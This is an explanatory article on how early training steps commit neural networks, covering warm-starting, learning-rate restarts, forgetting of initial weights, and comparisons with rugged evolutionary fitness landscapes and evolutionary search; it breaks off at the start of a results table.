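Early data can do harm even when the images aren't blurred. Companies whose data arrive gradually would like to keep training their existing model, which is called warm-starting, instead of starting over from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. With plain gradient descent, it reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the images from the start. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The accuracies are low because the training used a small learning rate and no image augmentation.

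The warm-started networks fitted their training data just as well as the fresh ones, but a few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to lower their test accuracy. Logistic regression, whose loss landscape is a single bowl, lost less than a point of test accuracy.

*A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the gap and found that adding the data in more stages made it larger. Phasing in the remaining images smoothly did not remove it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), however, found that networks have less trouble learning new things when their environment changes gradually.

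Ash and Adams closed the gap with a trick they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they set

θ(new) = λ θ(old) + small random noise

with λ between 0 and 1. In a simple ReLU network without added constants, shrinking all the weights scales the outputs but leaves the predicted labels the same. The network therefore keeps much of what it has learned, and it still trained faster than a fresh one.

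### Resetting the learning rate

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) offers a simpler remedy for both problems. In the main blur experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs started on the sharp images with only 5% of its original learning rate.

Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 on the same kind of schedule and reproduced the damage from blur. Starting with only 1,000 images did even more damage. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value as the full, clean data arrived, the damage from the small subset disappeared, and so did most of the damage from blur. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, while restarting below the rate the schedule had already reached made the damage worse.

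Achille and colleagues had argued that a falling learning rate could not explain critical periods, because they also found a critical period at a constant rate. But that constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main runs. A network that takes small steps throughout may be as stuck as one whose steps have shrunk, so their control does not contradict Pawlak's result.

A network recovering this way, with its learning rate reset, gets the same 160 epochs of clean data, on the same schedule, as a network trained from scratch, so it saves no training time. Ash and Adams had already tried twelve combinations of batch size and learning rate. The warm-started networks that caught up with fresh ones took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from, so they seem to have caught up by forgetting what they learned in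 the first stage.

Some damage is also easy to miss. When Pawlak blurred only certain classes in the first stage, the finished network often mistook images from the clean classes for members of the blurred ones, even though overall accuracy remained high. Restarting the learning rate was less effective against these errors.

### Why larger steps would help

Gradient descent can settle only where the highest curvature is below about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 2,000 to 20, so a network in a sharper valley is forced out. Networks trained on blurred images kept a higher Fisher information even after the blur ended, which suggests they were in more sharply curved regions. Larger steps also amplify minibatch noise, which helps drive a network out of sharp regions and can keep it in flat ones.

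The size of the weights matters too. In a network with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant may leave the output unchanged, so a step counts only in proportion to the weights it changes. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the effective learning rate

η̃ = η / ‖θ‖²

for gradient descent. If the weight vector doubles in length during the first stage, the effective rate falls to a quarter, even on a constant schedule.

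In one experiment, image classifiers trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When the length of the weights was held fixed and the learning rate was raised for the second stage, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. When the weights could grow, raising the rate changed the network's features less and did not fully close the accuracy gap between the groups. Shrink and perturb may work partly by raising the effective learning rate, which quadruples when the weights are halved. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that a method for rescaling the weights during training did better than shrink and perturb on a warm-started VGG-16.

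The increase in learning rate has to be temporary, because a network also needs small steps to converge. Berariu and colleagues found that using a constant learning rate ten times higher in the second stage closed much, but not all, of the warm-start gap. They suggest that the lack of a period of small steps could explain the rest.

Recovery can be slow even without a barrier, because the examples that would drive it are rare. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) analyses two ReLU units that early training has made nearly identical. To separate, they need inputs that activate one unit but not the other. If the angle between their weight vectors is δ, such inputs make up a fraction δ/π of all inputs. At 0.001 radians, that is about one input in 3,100, so with minibatches of 128, one appears about every 25 steps.

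### Forgetting the initial scale

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trained network still depends on the scale of its random starting weights. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from starting weights at scales between 0.1 and 2.5. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every setting reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Extending the runs from 300 epochs to 5,000 left the spread in test accuracy essentially unchanged.

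Under the same conditions, Adam, AdamW and Muon reduced the spread to between 4.0 and 4.7 points. A standard tuned recipe for gradient descent (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and image augmentation) reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

A network with two weights shows why the number of epochs is a poor measure of forgetting. Let its output be w₁w₂x. As in the network with two hidden units, gradient flow preserves the imbalance between the layers, here D = w₁² − w₂². Steps of finite size do change it. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂, one step gives

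D(next) = (1 − η²g²) D

As long as minibatch noise keeps g away from zero, D keeps shrinking. The noise contributes to g² in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size, so the forgetting adds up as

T(SGD) = (1/b) Σ ηₖ²

over all steps k. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on minibatches.) Das and colleagues use such sums as clocks that measure how far forgetting has gone.

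Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, whether or not the network fits its data. The clock for weight decay is T(L2) = λ Σ ηₖ, and the decay multiplies D by e^(−2T(L2)). Adam gives each weight its own step length, which generally changes D by an amount proportional to η instead of η² at each step, so its clock is Σ ηₖ.

For the runs that kept the spread of 26.5 points, 300 epochs on 40,000 images at a batch size of 128 come to 93,750 steps. Ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate,

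T(SGD) = 93,750 × 0.001² / 128 ≈ 0.0007

Training for 5,000 epochs raises the clock value only to 0.012. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. The original settings would take about 1.9 million epochs to reach that value. The same formula gives the other clock values in the table, which covers runs without weight decay.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | T(SGD) | Spread in test accuracy |
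|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls as the clock value rises, with one small exception. Weight decay reduces the spread faster. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 gives T(L2) = 0.94, which would leave 15% of D in the two-weight network. The spread in the ResNet was 17.4 points. Raising the decay to 0.005 gives T(L2) = 4.7, which would leave less than 0.01% of D, and the ResNet's spread fell below one point. Das and colleagues derive the clocks from simple linear networks and offer them as a guide to their results, which all come from ResNets on CIFAR-10.

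Adam nearly erased the effect of the initial scale, but early data can still have a lasting effect under Adam. With this optimizer, Ash and Adams found a 3.6-point drop from warm-starting, and Achille and colleagues found a critical period. Erasing the effect of scale also does not bring runs into one basin. In the fork experiments, well-tuned image classifiers that split at the start of training reached similar accuracy in different basins.

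### What task order leaves behind

Traces of early training can also persist after a difference in accuracy disappears. In the task-order experiment in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, pairs of small convolutional networks learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 in opposite orders, with ten epochs for each set. Both networks in each pair then trained on all ten digits.

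In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The experimenter compared how two of their hidden layers represented the same images, using a score that is zero when the patterns of similarity between images match exactly. The pairs with matched accuracy averaged 0.139 and disagreed on about 3% of predictions. Five pairs trained on the common data for 50,000 steps, five times as long as the rest, and still averaged 0.190.

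Neither network had lost information about the digits. A new linear classifier, trained on a late hidden layer with 500 examples of each digit, did about equally well for both networks. But the networks made mostly different mistakes. After 10,000 shared training steps, their error rates were about 1.4% and 1.5%, and they disagreed on 2.7% of images, close to the 2.9% expected if they never misclassified the same image.

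The effect also appeared when the first two tasks used the same digits, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of each negative value, lowered the score from 0.155 to 0.115 in five pairs. This suggests that inactive units help preserve the early order, although five pairs are too few to confirm this.

These networks trained without weight decay, so one of the strongest causes of forgetting in the initialization experiments was absent. The score would also be easier to interpret alongside a score from pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but in different random batches. Even a one-bit change to the starting weights can produce networks that disagree on many images, so some of the difference may have little to do with task order.

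### Leaving the basin

A higher learning rate can carry a network across a barrier. *SGDR* (2016) introduced a schedule that lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, then raises it again while keeping the current weights. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with this schedule and saved the network just before the restarts at epochs 30, 70 and 150. The training loss rose far above its endpoint levels along the straight lines from the first two saved networks to the third. An ordinary run with a falling learning rate had no such barrier between its checkpoints.

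By the straight-line definition, the restarts moved the network to a different basin. In the fork experiments, a VGG-16 had committed to a basin within its first three epochs, so a restart can undo a commitment that ordinary training noise does not. Gotmare and colleagues write more cautiously that the saved networks do not appear to lie in different basins. They use "basin" loosely, to mean a separate hollow in a two-dimensional slice of the landscape, and they also found a curved low-loss path between the networks.

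In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) applied similar cycles to a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, hoping to collect varied networks for an ensemble. Short cycles with low learning rates kept the network in the basin it shared with other fine-tuned copies. Long cycles with high rates moved it out of the basin, but each successive network was less accurate because it lost the benefits of pre-training. By contrast, forgetting helped the networks that had started on blurred images, because their early training had taught them something false.

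Evidence that a network has regained accuracy, forgotten its initial scale or left a basin is therefore not evidence that it has done the other two. Pawlak showed that restarted networks regain their accuracy, but they could do so with or without changing basins. One could test whether they change basins by copying a network at the moment the sharp images return, restarting the learning rate in only one copy, and measuring the barrier between the two after both finish training.

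## What do rugged fitness landscapes show about early steps?

Evolution is also a search that can get stuck, a problem biologists have worried about since 1932. Some fitness landscapes are small enough to map completely, so researchers can list every route and see which early steps rule out which endpoints. A single early mutation can make the best solution unreachable by changing which later mutations help. But many endpoints can usually be reached from a given starting point, even on very rugged landscapes.

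### Climbing one mutation at a time

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which gives each genotype a height equal to its fitness. A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence (here, the letters at a few sites in it), and fitness is how well the organism reproduces. Evolution therefore moves uphill, whereas neural network training moves downhill to reduce loss. Wright feared that fitness landscapes have enormous numbers of peaks, most of them low, and that natural selection would leave populations stuck on the low ones.

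A landscape can have several peaks only if there is epistasis, meaning that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present. Without epistasis, each site has a best letter regardless of the others, and a population can collect the improvements in any order. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that later changes then do not depend on earlier ones and history has no lasting influence. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that multiple peaks require a strong form called reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations switches between helpful and harmful depending on whether the other is present.

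Theorists usually model the climb as an adaptive walk. Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol (2024) explain in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* that this requires mutations to be so rare that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next appears. The population then shares one genotype, which changes one mutation at a time. If the population is large, only helpful mutations take over, so the walk always goes uphill and stops at the first peak it reaches.

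A greedy walk always moves to the fittest neighbour. Real populations are less selective, because most new mutations die out by chance, even helpful ones. In a population of size N, a mutation with relative advantage s takes over with a probability of about

ρ = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a large population, a new mutation with a small selective advantage s has a probability close to 2s of spreading to the whole population, so a mutation with twice the advantage is about twice as likely to be the next step.

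### Three sites and two peaks

Three sites, each either 0 or 1, give eight possible genotypes. The table assigns each genotype a fitness and lists the peaks that an uphill walk from it can still reach.

| Genotype | Fitness | Uphill steps | Peaks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.2 | 100, 010, 001 | 101 and 011 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 101 | 101 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 011 | 011 |
| 001 | 0.3 | 101, 011 | 101 and 011 |
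| 110 | 0.3 | 100, 010, 111 | 101 and 011 |
| 111 | 0.6 | 101, 011 | 101 and 011 |
| 101 | 0.7 | none | 101 (a peak) |
| 011 | 0.8 | none | 011 (the highest peak) |

All three first steps from 000 are improvements. After a step to 100, the walk can reach only the lower peak, 101, and after a step to 010 it can reach only the higher one, 011. A step to 001 gains the least but leaves both peaks reachable. A greedy walk steps to 100 because that gains the most, and it ends at the lower peak.

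If the chance of each step is proportional to its gain, the first step is 100 with probability 1/2, 010 with probability 1/3 and 001 with probability 1/6. From 001, the gains are 0.4 towards 101 and 0.5 towards 011. The chance of ending at the lower peak is therefore

1/2 + (1/6 × 4/9) ≈ 0.57

If every uphill step were equally likely, it would be exactly one half. In the proportional version, the first step determines the outcome in five out of six runs.

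The greedy walk goes wrong because sites 1 and 2 conflict. Changing either one helps, but changing both is worse than changing only one. While site 3 is 0, changing site 1 helps more. Once site 3 is 1, changing site 2 helps more, but a walk that has already changed site 1 can't switch without first losing fitness. *Initial mutations direct alternative pathways of protein evolution* (2011) describes this dependence on the first random mutation as particularly strong where mutations can change from helpful to harmful.

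### Getting off a peak

A walk could go from 101 to the higher peak through 111, with fitness falling only from 0.7 to 0.6 before rising to 0.8. By the formula above, a mutant with this disadvantage has about a 2% chance of taking over a population of 10, but only about a one in eight trillion chance in a population of 100. The landscape is the same in both cases, so how firmly a population has committed depends on how much randomness is left in the search.

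Very large populations can also cross a fitness valley by what biologists call stochastic tunnelling. A few 111 mutants can survive at low numbers long enough for one of them to mutate again, to 011, and its descendants then take over. The less fit 111 genotype never has to spread through the whole population.

Weaker selection can also lead populations to a higher first peak. Servajean and colleagues modelled populations split into groups that exchange migrants. On most rugged landscapes, migration patterns that weakened selection led to a higher first peak on average, but the climb took longer and average fitness was lower in the long run. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) likewise reports that small populations can have an advantage, in simulations on random landscapes and on a landscape with three sites. Minibatch noise had a roughly similar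 effect in the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, where noisier runs settled later and reached flatter solutions.

### More sites and more interactions

Stuart Kauffman's NK model extends the example to any number of sites. Each of N sites adds a random amount to the fitness, which depends on the letters at that site and K others. With K = 0 there is no epistasis and only one peak. With K = N − 1, known as the house-of-cards model, changing any site redraws every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses.

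In a house-of-cards landscape, a genotype is a peak if it has the highest fitness among itself and its neighbours. With L sites and a possible letters at each, a genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours, so, as *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) explains, the chance is

P(peak) = 1 / ((a − 1)L + 1)

For three sites with two letters this is 1/4. Eight genotypes would have two peaks on average, the same number as in the example.

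Raising K makes the landscape more rugged, but a more rugged landscape does not always block more uphill paths. Srivastava and colleagues describe how uphill paths between distant genotypes almost disappear in NK landscapes with many sites and a small, fixed K, although such paths are common in the far more rugged house-of-cards landscape. When each site interacts with only a few others, some pairs of sites conflict regardless of the rest of the genotype. Sites 1 and 2 in the example are such a pair, because changing both is worse than changing one whether site 3 is 0 or 1. An uphill walk that settles such a conflict one way can never reach a genotype that settles it the other way. When every site interacts with every other, a later mutation elsewhere can remove the conflict.

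### An enzyme with 514 peaks

Until recently, biologists could measure only small landscapes. In 2006, Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. Only 18 of the 120 possible orders of adding the mutations raised resistance at every step.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a much larger landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters with four options each give 262,144 versions of the gene. They grew bacteria carrying these versions together in a low dose of the drug and used DNA sequencing to measure how each version's share of the population changed.

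About 93% of the versions did not work. The researchers analysed the largest connected part of the landscape, which contained about 18,000 working versions and the broken ones next to them, and had 514 peaks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) calculates that random fitnesses would have produced about 644 peaks, so by this measure the landscape is almost as rugged as a random one.

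Most of the peaks (408) were less fit than the ordinary gene. Yet 76.5% of a million simulated adaptive walks from random starts ended on one of the 74 high peaks. A typical high peak could be reached from 69% of all the versions in the landscape by uphill steps alone, while a typical low peak could be reached from only 28 versions. Any two high peaks shared about 90% of their starting points, so all 74 effectively share one large basin.

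A walk's starting point is a weak predictor of which high peak it will reach. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 starting versions. Walks from the same start reached about 30 different high peaks on average, and only 36% of the walks ended at the most common one.

Walks often settled on a group of peaks immediately and on a particular peak only later. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids, aspartic or glutamic acid, at position 27 of the enzyme. Another group of peaks, most of them of intermediate fitness, has cysteine there. The starting points for the two groups overlapped by less than 2% on average. Among walks that reached a high peak, 78% began by acquiring aspartic or glutamic acid. Many of these first steps probably involved little choice, because most starting versions of the enzyme did not work and had only one or two working neighbours. The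 forked networks similarly committed to a wide region well before their final weights were fixed.

Peaks that are about equally good in one environment can differ in another. Some mutations found among the high DHFR peaks also protect against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, and others do not, so bacteria that look equally fit would evolve differently if a doctor switched drugs. This is a close parallel to the BERT copies that scored alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on unusual ones.

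It is unclear how typical DHFR is, since nine letters are a tiny part of one gene. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) collects 155 landscapes in which researchers measured every combination, but these average only about 14,000 variants each.

### Basins that overlap

Biologists use "basin of attraction" in two ways, both different from the straight-line sense used for neural networks. A peak's greedy basin contains every genotype from which a greedy walk reaches that peak. *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) explains that a greedy walk has no randomness, so each genotype leads to exactly one peak and belongs to only one greedy basin. A peak's adaptive basin contains every genotype from which some uphill path reaches the peak, and one genotype can belong to many adaptive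 basins.

In the three-site example, the greedy basin of 101 contains three genotypes and that of 011 contains five. The adaptive basins contain six each, and four genotypes belong to both. An adaptive walk from any of those four, including 000, can still reach either peak.

Overlap this large is normal in random landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 calculation by Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug for house-of-cards landscapes with four letters and many sites. On average, about 52.8% of all genotypes have an uphill path to a given peak. The average genotype can also reach about 52.8% of the peaks, because both averages count the same genotype–peak pairs. A landscape can therefore have a vast number of peaks while a random starting point rules out only about half of them.

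A walk then becomes committed mainly by climbing. In these landscapes, an uphill path between two distant genotypes almost certainly exists if the gap between their fitness ranks is above a threshold, and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. A walk that starts near the bottom can therefore reach high peaks all over the landscape. As it climbs, the gap between it and even the highest peaks shrinks below the threshold, and it can no longer reach distant peaks.

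Some kinds of epistasis guarantee that every fitness peak can be reached from a particular starting genotype. Suppose that any set of added mutations helps less, or harms more, the more other mutations are already present. Krug and his coauthors proved that the unmutated genotype can then reach every peak by adding that peak's mutations in any order. Real mutations often follow a looser version of this rule, with smaller gains as fitness rises.

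Evolution may rarely take a path even when it exists. The genotype 000 can reach both peaks, but a greedy walk from it never reaches the higher one. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues argue against using basin sizes to judge how easy a landscape is to search. They propose a score that weights each peak's fitness by how often walks end there.

### Replaying the citrate experiment

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain of *E. coli*. They have since evolved separately for tens of thousands of generations in a liquid with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability, and by generation 33,000 the cells that could use citrate dominated that population.

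Researchers had kept frozen samples throughout, so they could run a fork experiment on living cells by restarting evolution from different points. If the change needed only one rare mutation, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce it. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells grown from 60 early samples. Some later samples did evolve the ability again. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that all of these came from generation 20,000 or later.

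This is direct evidence that earlier mutations changed the odds of a later innovation. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) identified one of these mutations, in a gene for an enzyme that makes citrate. The mutation helped the first weak citrate users survive. But even the later samples seldom produced citrate users, so chance still mattered after earlier mutations had made the innovation more likely.

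Leon and colleagues then found that the early block had been misunderstood. They inserted the first citrate mutation into the ancestor and into 23 strains from different times before the ability appeared. In the ancestor, the mutation seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could measure. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. In the lineage that gained the ability, further mutations then made it helpful again, and it raised fitness by just over 2%.

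A first step towards using citrate was therefore probably available from the start, but mutations with larger immediate benefits would have outcompeted it. Some of those mutations then made the step harmful. Selection had favoured immediate gains at the expense of later ones, as in the greedy walk from 000, but here later mutations reversed the harm.

The long wait also depended on the experiment's conditions. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) reports that when citrate was the only carbon source, *E. coli* evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations, through the same type of mutation. Stronger selection can thus quickly produce an outcome that would otherwise depend on a long series of accidents.

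Apart from citrate use, the twelve populations turned out much alike. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while any two typically differed by only a few per cent. The Pythia language models also performed similarly overall across seeds, with a rare difference in one ability.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

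Interactions make history matter in both evolution and neural network training. A tiny change to the starting weights altered the predictions of networks with hidden layers but not those of a linear model. Similarly, early mutations have no lasting influence without epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. The largest difference is that evolution tries random mutations one at a time, while gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once.

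Continuous values and gradients don't remove the trap by themselves. Suppose that the three sites in the example can take any values x, y and z between 0 and 1, with fitness

f = 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.2y + 0.1z − 0.4xy + 0.1xz + 0.3yz − 0.2xyz

This keeps the fitnesses of the eight original genotypes and blends smoothly between them. If we start at 000 and follow the gradient uphill, all three sites rise at first. Site 2 gets nearly 30% of the way to 1, but by then the change in site 1 has made increasing site 2 harmful, so site 2 falls back to 0. The climb ends at 101, the lower peak.

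The number of dimensions matters more. Each added site gives a genotype another possible way up, so any one genotype is less likely to be a peak. But the number of genotypes grows faster than that likelihood falls, so the number of peaks rises. A random landscape with 20 two-letter sites has about 50,000 peaks on average, compared with two for three sites. High dimension therefore helps only if the landscape has more structure than a random one. Loss landscapes do, since curved low-loss paths connect solutions that have high loss on the straight line between them. Adding possible letters at each site can open similar detours on fitness landscapes. However, in one set of models that Srivastava and colleagues review, the extra letters lowered the chance of reaching the highest peak even though they opened more uphill paths to it.

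A trained network can keep drifting along the bottom of a flat valley, so an isolated peak is also a poor model of it. A closer biological counterpart is a neutral network, a large set of genotypes that all produce the same trait and are linked by harmless mutations. For example, many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. A population can wander through such a set until it comes next to something better, so it is not committed in the way a walk stuck at 101 is.

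An adaptive walk may still take a very long time to leave a plateau. In a computer model of evolving body shapes called Biomorphs, 68% of adaptive walks stopped at a local peak, and the other 32% were still moving around on large plateaus after a million steps. Biologists call these plateaus entropic traps and have found them easier to escape than peaks.

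## Does evolutionary search over network weights commit early?

Some kinds of evolutionary search commit early, but for different reasons than gradient descent does. A genetic algorithm breeds a population of networks, which can lose nearly all its variety within about a dozen generations. Evolution strategies adjust a single network, whose weights keep drifting even after it has solved the task. In a 2026 comparison, they still ended in the same basin as a gradient-based method that started from the same pre-trained model. The order of early discoveries may also shape a network's internal structure without changing its output, judging by networks that people bred to draw pictures.

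### A population or a single centre

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks, each with its own weights. In every generation it scores the networks, picks parents that score well, and makes new networks by combining parents (crossover) and adding small random changes (mutation). The population can start out spread over many basins, whereas a gradient descent run has only one set of weights at a time.

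Evolution strategies keep one list of weights θ, the centre. Each step makes N copies of it, adds a different random change σε to each copy, and scores the results. Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the change. The centre then moves towards the changes that scored well. If F is the score, the average direction of the move is

(1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

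where E is the average over all possible ε. This is exactly the gradient of E[F(θ + σε)], a blurred landscape in which the height at each point is an average over the points around it. With enough copies, evolution strategies therefore behave like gradient descent on a blurred landscape.

Blurring removes narrow peaks and leaves broad ones. It multiplies the height of ripples with wavelength w by exp(−2π²σ²/w²), so ripples of wavelength 2σ keep less than 1% of their height and ripples of wavelength 10σ keep about 82%. Blurring doesn't help in the three-site example from the previous section, because each term of the fitness formula is a constant times a product of different variables. Independent random changes to those variables average out and leave the formula as it was (if we let the variables go outside the range 0 to 1). With very many copies, evolution strategies would therefore follow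 the gradient from 000 to the lower peak.

Recent work on language models uses very few copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, note that earlier research needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies to track the gradient consistently, while current methods use about 30. The update is

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the score of copy i, rescaled so that the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

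When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 randomly changed copies eventually scored worse than the centre, yet the centre kept improving. In so many dimensions, the random changes all have nearly the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences between their scores still show which directions are better. A search that accepted only better offspring would have stopped once no copy beat the centre, as an adaptive walk stops at a peak.

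### How one ancestor takes over

Genetic algorithms often choose parents by tournament. The algorithm draws a few members of the population at random, and the best of them becomes a parent (*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, 2023). Larger tournaments make selection stronger. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) defines takeover time as an estimate of how long the best individual takes to fill the whole population.

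We can work this out for selection alone, without mutation or crossover. Let q be the share of the population that does not descend from the best network. A tournament of size s misses the best network's descendants only if all s entrants come from this share, so on average q becomes q^s in the next generation. With one best network among n, q starts at 1 − 1/n, and after t generations it is

(1 − 1/n)^(s^t) ≈ e^(−s^t / n)

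Takeover is essentially complete when this falls to 1/n, which leaves about one unrelated network. Solving for t gives the formula that David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published in 1991:

t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For a population of 1,000 and tournaments of two, t is about 13 generations. Tournaments of seven cut this to about five. With tournaments of two, a population of a million would take about 24 generations, which is less than twice as long for a population a thousand times larger.

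A tournament depends only on rank, so a network that is slightly better than the rest takes over as fast as one that is twice as good. The best network can still disappear by chance. In the first generation, it wins two tournaments on average, but it has about a 13% chance of winning none.

Mutation adds variety during the takeover, but small mutations produce networks close to their parents, so the whole population can end up clustered around one early leader even if another region contains better solutions. Engineers call this premature convergence. The population commits by losing the alternatives, so no barrier needs to form.

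### Why crossover often fails

Crossover could in principle combine good parts from different regions, but it can fail when the parents order their neurons differently. For example, the two-unit network that computes |x| has one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and a copy with the units swapped computes the same function. If a child takes its first unit from one of these networks and its second from the other, both of its units respond to the same sign. On the training examples 1 and −1, it outputs 2 for one and 0 for the other, so its loss is 1, the same as that of a network that always outputs zero.

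Larger networks have the same problem. Suppose two parents have hidden units with the same roles in a different order, and the child takes the unit at each position from either parent at random. For any role whose position differs between the parents, the child has a one in four chance of missing that role and a one in four chance of getting it twice.

One remedy is to match the neurons before crossing the networks. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, gives each new connection a permanent number when it first appears, then lines up connections with the same number. Networks with a recent common ancestor also tend to have their neurons in the same order, which makes them easier to cross. Crossover therefore works best once a population has lost most of the variety it could have combined. Similarly, in the fork experiments, copies that split late were easy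 to average but differed less.

### Keeping options open

NEAT also slows takeover by dividing the population into species of similar networks. Networks compete mainly within their own species, so a new design has time to improve before it has to beat the best established one.

Novelty search goes further and ignores the score. It selects networks whose behaviour differs most from that of the current population and an archive of earlier networks (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023, *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*). One behaviour can't easily take over, because it stops being novel as it spreads. However, choosing the most unusual networks in every generation may reduce variety in the long run. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that some networks act as traps, as local peaks do in ordinary search. These networks behave very differently from their offspring,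 but the offspring all behave alike, so selecting these networks produces little new behaviour.

A search can also drift along a plateau, as natural populations do, by accepting changes that leave the score the same. *The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) describes a more guided search, which remembers all the plateau points it has scored and favours those whose neighbours have scored best. The paper tests this search on NK landscapes with added plateaus, not on neural networks, and reports that considering the whole plateau and guiding the search both matter.

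### How rugged is the landscape?

The value of these methods depends partly on how rugged the landscape is. Gašperov and Đurasević say that the map from a network's weights to its behaviour is typically highly rugged, but that this need not hinder a search for variety. They also say that researchers have paid very little attention to the fitness landscapes of evolving networks.

Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, measured ruggedness by autocorrelation. They took walks of 30 mutations, moving each time to the best of three random mutants, and calculated the correlation between scores a few steps apart. They counted a landscape as smooth if the correlation was above 0.15. On handwritten digits, the landscape was generally smooth for mutations that changed the settings of a layer or of the training process. It was more rugged for mutations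 that added or removed layers, and the correlation between scores four steps apart fell below the threshold.

In these experiments, evolution searched over network designs, and gradient descent trained each design's weights for eight epochs. The results therefore do not show how rugged the landscape is when evolution changes the weights themselves.

### Evolution strategies and GRPO from the same start

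*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, and trained on 200 examples per task.

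| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
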